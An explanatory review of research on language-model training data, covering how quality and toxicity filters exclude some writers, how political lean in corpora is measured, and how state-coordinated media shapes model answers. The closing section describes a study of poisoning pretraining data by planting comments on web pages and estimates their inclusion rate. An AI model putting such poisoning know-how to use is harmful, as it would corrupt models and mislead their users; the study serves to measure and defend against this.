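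Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts labelled African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, but two problems with the sample weaken this evidence. The White Mainstream English texts were about 50% longer, and many quality filters reward length. The researchers also chose the texts with the dialect classifier that their own annotators had often found to be wrong. If many of the texts labelled African American Language were really lists of search terms, a good filter should score them low.

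The second experiment used genuine African American speech, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored conversation transcripts higher than both lyrics and tweets, so the kind of text makes a large difference even within one dialect. The experiment included no matching texts from white speakers, so it cannot show how much the filters penalise the dialect itself.

The reference text used to train a quality filter can also reverse which group loses a larger share of its mentions. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, word lists and toxicity filters removed more of the mentions of Western women than of Western men, but a quality filter trained on Reddit-recommended pages removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

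### How small gaps multiply

A page must pass every filter, so the overall survival rate is the product of the rates at each filter. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of incoming pages that a filter keeps.

| | Group A | Group B | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language filter | 95% | 85% | 1.12 |
| Rules | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Quality classifier | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| All three | 21.4% | 10.2% | 2.10 |

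Each of the three gaps is at most 15 percentage points, but together they make a page from group A twice as likely to be kept as a page from group B. If group B wrote 20% of the crawled pages, its pages would make up 11% of the corpus.

The published survival rates cannot be multiplied this way because Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately on the full set of pages. If the rules have already removed most of the pages that the classifier would reject, the classifier adds little to the gap. Measuring the combined effect requires running the filters in order, which outsiders can do only when the developer publishes all of them.

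Two later steps, deduplication and mixing, change the balance of the training data again. Ettinger and colleagues note that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better, a signal that deduplication removes. They then repeat the pages that their classifier scores highly, so how often a page appears depends on the classifier's score instead of the original number of copies.

Mixing then changed the sources' shares. Web pages made up 87% of the text the Olmo 3 team collected but 76% of the text used to train the model. Computer code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%, and mathematical web pages from 0.4% to 2.6%. This gave people who write code or mathematics more influence over the model, at the expense of everyone else who writes on the web.

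### Filters in current corpora

The school newspaper study and *AboutMe* tested filters from models that are now several generations old, but developers still use the same types of filters, including in the Olmo 3 pipeline. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text for Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, was the top 10% of pages by classifier score. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, also uses a quality classifier, but with a threshold so low that it removes only the noisiest pages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends classifiers built for English pages to other languages.

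Olmo 3's classifier used chatbot conversations and explanations as its reference text, instead of Wikipedia and books. The school newspaper figures therefore do not apply to it, and a new test is needed to find out which kinds of writing it scores highly.

Some newer corpora appear to contain even less African American Language. Deas and colleagues' dialect classifier gave that label to 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only educational pages. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so filtering probably accounts for most of this 200-fold difference, even if many of the labels are wrong.

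Outsiders can run such tests only on open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers had removed harmful text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention a method. Google's report on Gemma said only that the company had used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content".

### The case for filtering

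Much of the raw web is spam, boilerplate and pornography, and developers filter it because that usually produces better models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit by training 28 models of the same size on different versions of two corpora and giving them the same tests.

Removing the 9% of C4 that a quality classifier scored lowest raised a model's question-answering performance by 2.5% on average. Performance improved by about 6% on academic and biomedical questions but fell by 2.2% on questions about books. Stricter thresholds helped less on average, and the strictest, which removed more than half the corpus, lowered performance on questions about books by 6.7%.

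The models trained on "high-quality" text also produced more toxic language. Books may partly explain this, since they score high on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than most web pages. They cannot be the whole reason, because removing the highest-scoring pages also made the models more toxic.

Filtering by toxicity had the opposite effect, making models less likely to produce abuse but worse at recognising it and at answering ordinary questions. A toxicity filter that left 76% of the corpus lowered question-answering performance by 2.0%, while a quality filter that left 73% raised it by 1.2%, so the loss of text alone does not explain the drop. A developer therefore has to choose between a model that rarely produces abuse and one that is good at spotting it, for example to moderate a forum. The study did not measure whose writing each filter removed, so it cannot show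 whether the gains came at the expense of any particular group.

A looser threshold for quality filters might keep most of their benefit while excluding fewer people. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these filters help mainly by removing bad text in bulk, and that small, highly selective datasets lack variety. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one.

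Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computing power, models do best with no filtering. They trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered text if trained long enough. If this holds at full scale, developers could one day stop excluding these writers without making their models worse. But the researchers estimate that the full crawl would not beat a rule-filtered corpus until training used around 10³⁰ calculations, far more than for any current model. Until then, developers who want the best model for their money have a reason to keep filtering.

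## Counting political lean in a training corpus

Even a classifier is too slow to label every document in a large corpus. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours to classify 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need about 266 years to classify the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline. Researchers therefore classify a random sample, search the whole corpus for chosen terms, or count documents by the known political lean of their source websites.

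### Drawing a random sample

A corpus is often too large to load at once, and the number of documents in it may be unknown. Reservoir sampling handles both problems by drawing a random sample of N documents in a single pass. The program starts with the first N documents as its sample. It then adds each later document, number i, with probability N/i, and each added document replaces a randomly chosen one already in the sample.

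If there is room for only one document, the second replaces the first with probability 1/2, and the third replaces whichever is there with probability 1/3. The first document is therefore kept with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the other two. Every document has an equal chance of being kept, however long the corpus is.

A random sample represents common material well but may contain little or no rare material. A sample of 200,000 from 9.7 billion documents includes about one in every 48,500. If 2,000 documents discuss a particular court case, there is only a 4% chance that the sample contains any of them.

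A sample of documents also gives a one-line forum reply the same weight as a book, although the model trains on far more words from the book. If a developer repeats high-scoring pages up to seven times, as in the Olmo team's example, a sample drawn before that step won't reflect the repetition.

### Searching for chosen terms

Searching a corpus works well for rare subjects because it covers every document. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced a set of tools for counting and searching text in large corpora. Developers who release such corpora typically describe how they built them but not what is in them.

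A later tool, infini-gram, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of "voting rights" next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the list. Searching a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 42 halvings. The index is huge, but *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that takes 7% of the space. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses infini-gram to find passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

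Exact search misses documents that use other words. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) measured this on 301 questions for which the relevant web documents were already known. Searching for keywords from the questions found 69.6% of those documents on average, but only 15.9% for the hardest tenth of questions. When a language model added synonyms and related terms, the figures rose to 85.0% and 45.4%, but the longer list of terms matched 3.8 million documents per question, of which only about 228 were relevant. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) instead accepts near matches to the search phrase.

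Political documents that a keyword search misses may lean differently from the ones it finds. In the instructions for their classifiers, Ceron and colleagues list "death tax" as right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning. A search for only one of these terms will mostly collect one side's writing.

Access is also a problem. Ruckdeschel and colleagues say that the indexes behind earlier tools are no longer public or that researchers have to host them themselves, and that infini-gram has the only index of a corpus this large that anyone can search.

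### Adding up sources

Many corpora record each page's web address, so an auditor can look up the site on a list of outlets with a known political lean. This takes little enough computation to run on a whole corpus, and the same method can count pages from state-run media.

Ceron and colleagues checked their classifiers against a list of 94 high-traffic American news outlets. They counted an outlet as left-leaning if human annotators had labelled more of its articles left than right, ignoring neutral ones. Of the 94 outlets, 74 leaned left and 20 leaned right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the pages from listed sites in RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the language model Falcon 2. Their share was 84.6% in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 79.9% in Dolmino 3, the selected data for the shorter training stage that follows.

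Left-leaning outlets make up 78.7% of the list, so they would have supplied 78.7% of the pages if every outlet had supplied the same number. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6 times as many pages as the average right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, 1.5 times as many in Dolma 3 and 1.1 times as many in Dolmino 3. The raw share better describes the text a model is trained on, but the per-outlet figure is a better guide to whether a typical left-leaning site is more likely to have many pages in the corpus.

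The list's 94 outlets also account for only about 1.6% of RefinedWeb and 0.1% of Dolmino 3. Because the list includes only news outlets, it probably misses a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text. In an earlier version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues looked at the 25 sites that supplied the most political text to the main corpus of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. Blogs among those sites supplied 17% of all right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while news outlets supplied 7% of right-leaning documents and 11% of left-leaning ones.

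Some researchers use lists of outlets' political leanings to train a classifier, labelling every article with the lean of its outlet. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that these models tend to learn to recognise the outlet rather than the political content of the article. A standard line about unsubscribing from a newsletter can be enough to identify the outlet. Such a classifier may do well on articles from outlets in its training data but fail on a blog that was not included.

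### Left and right in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues sampled six datasets: RefinedWeb, Dolma 3, Dolmino 3, two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3, and the Pile, an older corpus used to train the Pythia model. The samples ranged from roughly 145,000 to 474,000 documents. The researchers used two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to label each document left, right or neutral based on partisan vocabulary, support for one side's policies and one-sided coverage. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the researchers kept the partisan label. If the models picked opposite sides, they used Gemma's label.

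Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by factors of 1.66 to 6.28. About 5.4% of documents in the pretraining data were political enough to receive either label. The ratios were most skewed in the post-training data, which may partly reflect what developers use that data for. One common topic there had typical words including "harmful", "stereotypes", "respect", "request" and "assistant". Documents on this topic look like answers written to stop a model from insulting people, and it is debatable whether such answers should count as left-leaning.

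With samples this large, chance hardly affects the results, and the classifier's errors matter more. When the researchers sampled OLMo 2's main corpus twice for the earlier version, the left-leaning share came out at 4.1% and 4.3%.

The researchers tested the classifier on 4,434 news articles that two expert annotators had rated on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, with a third person settling disagreements. The classifier recognised only 59% of the left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones. Correcting only for missed documents would raise the lowest left-to-right ratio from 1.66 to about 2.1.

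False positives may work in the opposite direction. The published accuracy figures imply that each of the two models, on its own, labelled about 5% of non-left-leaning articles as left. If that rate held for web pages in general, there would be about as many false positives as documents labelled left or right in total. The true rate on web pages must be lower, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a news report. But the models were tested on news articles, so we don't know how much lower, and the error-correction formula doesn't help without that number. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of neutral pages as left, those pages would make up between a fifth and a third of everything it labelled left.

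The researchers also checked whether the documents labeled neutral included a lot of moderate political writing. They sorted 30,000 of these documents by topic and found mostly casual conversation, computer code, arithmetic, medicine and fiction. Only 658, or about 2%, were about "Government and Elections". Such documents are still a sizable share of the political writing, because only about 5% of pretraining documents received a partisan label.

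The classifiers' errors make the size of the lean uncertain. Its direction is better supported, because the source list also shows a left lean and does not depend on the classifiers' left-right labels. The earlier version of the study, which used a different classifier and the OLMo 2 data, also found more left-leaning documents in every dataset, although its left-to-right ratios ranged from 2.3 to 12.

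### Do models take after their data?

The second half of the study compared the datasets with the models trained on them. To find the models' positions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, which are websites that tell people which party is closest to their views. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times in total, across many wordings. The researchers combined the answers into a score for each of eight policy issues.

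For the documents, a language model judged whether each left- or right-leaning text supported or opposed the same eight policies. The score is

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so it runs from −1, when every document that takes a position is opposed, to +1, when every one is in favour. The table shows the counts for RefinedWeb from an appendix to the paper.

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
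|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

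The researchers treat support for the first four policies and opposition to the last four as left-leaning, so RefinedWeb leans left on all eight. The lean is strong on the environment and almost absent on migration.

The average correlation between the data's scores and the models' scores was 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of scores, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At first sight, this seems to be very strong evidence that models take their politics from their data.

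But each correlation is based on only eight issues. For Falcon, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, or from a moderate link to a near-perfect one. A correlation across eight issues has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so Pythia's correlation of 0.66 with the Pile could be chance. Averaging over several models does not solve this, because all of them were tested on the same eight issues.

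The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores. RefinedWeb and the Pile match at 0.997. This limits how different the results could have been. If a model correlates with corpus A at r, and corpus A with corpus B at s, the model's correlation with corpus B has to lie between

r × s − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and r × s + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If a model's correlation with one corpus is r = 0.88 and the correlation between the two corpora is s = 0.96, the model's correlation with the other corpus can be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.98. For RefinedWeb and the Pile, the range is 0.84 to 0.91. A model trained on only one of these two will therefore match the other about equally well, so a high correlation cannot show which corpus a model was trained on.

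The way the issues are coded raises the correlation further. Left-leaning text scores above zero on four policies and below zero on the other four, and so does a left-leaning model. Suppose a model leaned left by the same amount on every issue, scoring +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest. Its scores would correlate with the RefinedWeb column above at 0.91, slightly higher than the real models' average, even though its lean would not vary with how strongly its data leaned on each issue. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows little more than that the data and the models both lean left. A harder test would recode the scores so that positive always means left, then check whether models lean furthest left on the issues where their data does.

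The questionnaire and the documents may cover different topics. In the earlier version, the researchers noticed that the foreign policy statements mostly concerned the European Union, while the documents dealt with the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and American trade.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlation does not establish causation. A third factor could explain the correlation. For example, developers who prefer certain kinds of text when they filter a corpus may prefer similar views when they choose examples of good answers.

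### Supreme Court cases and a study of C4

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used term search to study narrower questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects from abortion to college athletes' pay, for which an existing survey had asked Americans whether they agreed with the outcome. For each case, they searched five corpora for a few keywords and the parties' names. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. Eight models also answered the survey questions 30 times each.

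Two of the models, both versions of the original OLMo, were trained on only one of these corpora, Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 points instead of eight, the interval around 0.63 is narrower, running from roughly 0.36 to 0.80, and excludes zero. The models' answers generally did not correlate significantly with American public opinion.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the political views of six of the eight models correlated significantly with those in Dolma and two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. The six included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is secret. The study also found that the three corpora closely resemble one another. GPT-4o may have learned from much the same web pages, but, as in the previous study, the correlation would look the same if it had picked up similar views in some other way.

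The study tested whether one correlation was significantly larger than another, a step many such studies skip. The larger version of Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its actual training data, and 0.48 with the opinions of Democratic voters. The difference was well within what chance could produce, so these results cannot show which the model resembles more.

The search terms add another uncertainty. The researchers retrieved about 14,800 documents from Dolma, between 57 and 2,005 per case, leaving out long ones. For a case on a late-term abortion procedure, one search phrase was "partial birth abortion", a name preferred by the procedure's opponents. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the documents for each case, the average ratings barely changed. The averages therefore don't depend on a handful of documents, but this test can't show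 what other keywords would have found. The searches also found few relevant documents in the post-training data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any in one dataset, and only ten in another, so the lack of a significant correlation there is weak evidence that post-training had no influence.

*From Data to Model in Bias*, the study of 15 topics in C4, had a language model label texts while playing several personas, so that the result would not depend on a single point of view. It found the strongest progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, which fits the high score for "liberal society" in RefinedWeb. C4 was fairly balanced on economic topics, but in RefinedWeb, documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by almost three to one.

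The two studies use different corpora and topics, and they also order their steps differently. Ceron and colleagues first discarded every document their classifier labelled neutral, then measured policy positions only in the rest. This could remove a dry article in favour of deregulation but keep an angry one against it. If so, part of the economic lean comes from the method. Running both procedures on the same corpus would show whether it does.

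### Documentation or balance

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document where their data came from and why they chose it, rather than to include equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, because disclosing these choices makes a company accountable for them. Xu and colleagues also want a "datasheet" for each corpus that lists its sources, filters and known biases, and they call for laws that require independent audits.

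Balancing the number of left- and right-leaning documents meaningfully would be hard. In the dataset with the highest ratio, a developer would have to delete 84% of the left-leaning documents or repeat the right-leaning ones about six times. Repetition gives more weight to whichever right-leaning sources the dataset already contains. In OLMo 2's version of Dolmino, these were almost entirely blogs. The more prominent of the other sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, which the researchers describe as fundamentalist Christian resources. Those sources would not represent the views of many conservatives.

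*From Data to Model in Bias* takes the opposing view that responsible development must include systematic curation of the data. Documentation alone does not change a model, so if models pick up the political lean of their training corpora, someone has to alter the corpora. The earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' paper suggested doing this by removing heavily politicised text before training.

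Such a filter could make the imbalance worse. Suppose a corpus contains 200 left-leaning documents and 100 right-leaning ones, and the developer deletes every document that the study's classifier labels as partisan. At the detection rates measured on news articles, 82 left-leaning documents and 25 right-leaning ones would remain. The corpus would contain far fewer partisan documents, but the ratio of left to right would rise from 2 to 3.3.

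Developers can also correct the model's answers instead of the corpus. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be even-handed on political topics and has published the automated test it uses to measure the result. This approach doesn't require agreement on what a balanced corpus looks like, but it can correct only the leans the test covers.

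## Tracing a slant from training data to a model's answers

The most direct way to find out whether some text slants a language model is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without it, and compare the answers. With a commercial model, only the developer can do that. Outside researchers can't see the training data, so they check separately whether the text is in the kind of corpus developers use, whether the model has learned it, whether such text can change a model's answers, and whether the commercial model's answers have the same slant as the text.

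In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues worked through these steps in six studies, five of them on China. They chose China partly because its government's control of the press leaves traces. Newspapers print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body, and earlier research had identified 530,694 of them. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection "state-coordinated media".

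### State phrasing in an open corpus

In the first study, the team looked for text from this collection in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared sequences of five consecutive words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure works out as

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. To reach that score, an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 1,600 would have to share 160 sequences, or 40% of the article's total, which is very unlikely if two people wrote them independently. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a third document, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

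CulturaX has 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, and 3.1 million of them (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, though the team's list of these sites is incomplete and the true share may be higher. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a service for reading fiction. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the process in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) as recirculation, in which the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. An auditor who counted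 only pages from state-run sites would probably miss most of this text, and a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of it.

The researchers also say that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia. For that figure, they counted Wikipedia's web addresses, which misses copies of its articles on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for the state articles, the ratio fell to 12.

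This study shows that the text is present in the kind of corpus developers use, but it does not establish the context in which the text appears. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, so a page that quotes an official speech at length to criticise it could count as a match. The method also cannot detect text that is missing because censors deleted it or writers censored themselves.

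In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls and found content from 325 of them. This shows that the crawl does not avoid censored sites, but it does not measure what share of the Chinese text comes from them.

### What commercial models have memorised

Commercial developers might have filtered this material out, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete sentences from state media. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, so they would rarely be able to complete randomly chosen sentences. The team instead used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of the rest of CulturaX.

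The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, then divided by the length of the longer one. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised, so a 20-character continuation could differ from a real ending of the same length by up to seven changes.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high as their rate for ordinary web phrases. The comparison is demanding because the web phrases included copyright notices and disclaimers that appear on huge numbers of pages.

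Official slogans are formulaic, but the models probably did not guess the endings, because the team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the other set. The models could also have learned the slogans from pages unrelated to state media, so the researchers tested three-sentence passages picked at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. Models reproduced some of those as well.

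The results make it very unlikely that developers had removed all state-coordinated text. But the percentages don't show how much of the training data is state-coordinated, because the team chose phrases that models were likely to have memorised. A model that can complete an official slogan may also describe it as propaganda, so memorising a slogan doesn't mean the model's answers will support it. If developers had to disclose their training data, researchers could search it directly instead of using this test.

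*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates. Some of the increase may come from changes in the method. A match anywhere in the answer now counts, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, so they had more chances to match. They also received an instruction to continue the text without commentary. These changes affect both kinds of phrase, so comparing state phrases with web phrases in the same model is safer than comparing new models with old ones.

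### Adding state articles to a model

In the third study, the team changed a model's training data and measured the result. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on three different sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- state-controlled news that was not scripted, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- other documents from CulturaX, of similar length.

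The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained every copy to follow instructions in the same way, in English. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was the more favourable one to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no change. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shift. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

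The original model and the version trained on 64,000 CulturaX documents both answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The two versions trained on news answered no. The one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

Because the three sets of documents had different effects, the shift can't come just from training on more Chinese text or more news about the same events. This is the strongest causal evidence in the six studies, and the team repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1. But both models are small by commercial standards, and the state articles were among the last texts each was trained on. Later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, and in a commercial model's training data the articles would be scattered among billions of other documents.

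The team also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, so it uses less compute than full training. Full training might produce a different result. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

Training on Chinese articles also changed answers in other languages. Among those tested, the effect was largest in Chinese written with traditional characters, then Japanese, then Korean. These languages share progressively fewer written characters, or pieces of text, with the articles' Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones.

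### The same questions in Chinese and English

If a commercial model has learned from Chinese state media, its answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated every answer into the other language. Nine research assistants could then compare two answers in a single language without knowing which came from the Chinese question.

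For 70 questions about China, they picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. The team registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

They then used language models as judges, with 828 questions about six countries. On China, the answer to the Chinese question was the more favourable one in these shares of comparisons:

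| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about the UK and the US produced no clear pattern. When the researchers used human labels to correct for the judges' mistakes, the results barely changed.

The study therefore shows that models aren't simply more positive about everything in Chinese. It cannot rule out that people who write in Chinese think better of their government of their own accord, or that post-training works differently in the two languages. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese. National pride wouldn't explain that, but friendly coverage in state media would, and so would a Chinese public with warmer views of those countries.

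Ahmed and colleagues avoided translating the questions by comparing two ways of writing Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where online censorship is less strict, mainly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different character codes.

The researchers found signs of censorship bias in every model they tested, and answers to questions in Traditional characters were more opinionated than answers to questions in Simplified characters. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, the answer in Simplified characters covered farming, festivals and dance, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in Traditional characters described surveillance and camps, and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

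This comparison doesn't have a neutral baseline either. People in Taiwan have their own political reasons to criticise Beijing, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the two scripts comes from censorship. The gap could also understate the influence of state media, since scripted articles in Simplified characters strongly affected answers in Traditional ones in the Llama 2 experiment.

Some models have no language gap. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese and English. Fifteen took inconsistent positions, while GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both languages. A consistent model can still have absorbed a slant. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could hide the gap by translating every question internally or by fine-tuning the model, without removing the influence of the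 training data.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that appears in both. *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, found that all nine newer models it covers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the figure on China was only 59%, because its English answers already strongly favoured the Chinese government. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compares different models' answers in the same language. It found that V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with odds of winning a comparison about 40 times those of the average model.

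The newer tests leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for V4 Pro. If a model mostly refuses the most sensitive questions, the published gap mainly reflects its answers to milder ones.

A government can also influence a model through the company that builds it. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The study did not measure tone, so it does not contradict the others. It suggests that training data may not be the main way a state shapes models built under its laws.

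### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions can be unusually pointed, so in the fifth study Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every prompt mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and once again all the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The earlier result therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' own phrasing.

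The team also looked at what Chinese-speaking users wanted when they raised politics with ChatGPT. In half of the sampled conversations, users asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. In another 30%, they wanted opinions or information, and in 18.4%, they wanted help with proofreading, translation or summaries.

Part of the gap may therefore have another explanation. A Chinese request for a school essay about the Party may call for an official tone, and a model may use that tone because it learned from its training data how such essays are written. The answer would then reflect the task more than any general slant on the Party. The study also did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

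### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This leaves out languages like Spanish, whose text comes from many countries with different media systems. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

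Models were generally more likely to give the more favourable answer in a country's own language when its media were less free. In the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the other models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the US and China in all these languages, so it doesn't come from some languages producing a warmer tone in general. The pattern mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, with one exception for Claude Sonnet.

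A correlation across countries is still weak evidence of a cause, because countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways. For example, a government's critics may live abroad or prefer to write in Russian or English, in which case its supporters would write a larger share of the text in the national language. The four models' agreement adds little evidence, since all four answered questions about the same 37 countries.

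*Cross-National Audit* reports the same pattern in newer models. Refusal rates vary widely in this study too. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result is based on answers to about two-thirds of the questions.

Institutions other than state media probably have this kind of influence too. In a smaller test, the team compared models' answers about national vaccine schedules and concluded that public health communication can also affect those answers, especially in languages that few people speak outside one country.

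Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six. There is good evidence that state text is common in an open corpus, that commercial models have learned some of it, and that such text can change a model's answers. The evidence is weakest that this text causes the language gaps in commercial models, which may have several causes at once. None of the six studies can show how much those gaps would shrink if a developer removed the state text.

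### Text planted on purpose

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models through their media, but the researchers expect governments to try in future. One way would be to post text on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of that text would reach a training corpus.

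Their method, HalfLife, follows a comment through the stages by which a web page enters a corpus:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage, so the three can be multiplied. The researchers estimated them on saved copies of real pages, without posting anything, and used filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. They estimated that attempts would succeed on about 0.13% of pages, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. That comparison assumes that someone tries to post on every page in the crawl, so a real campaign would reach far fewer pages.

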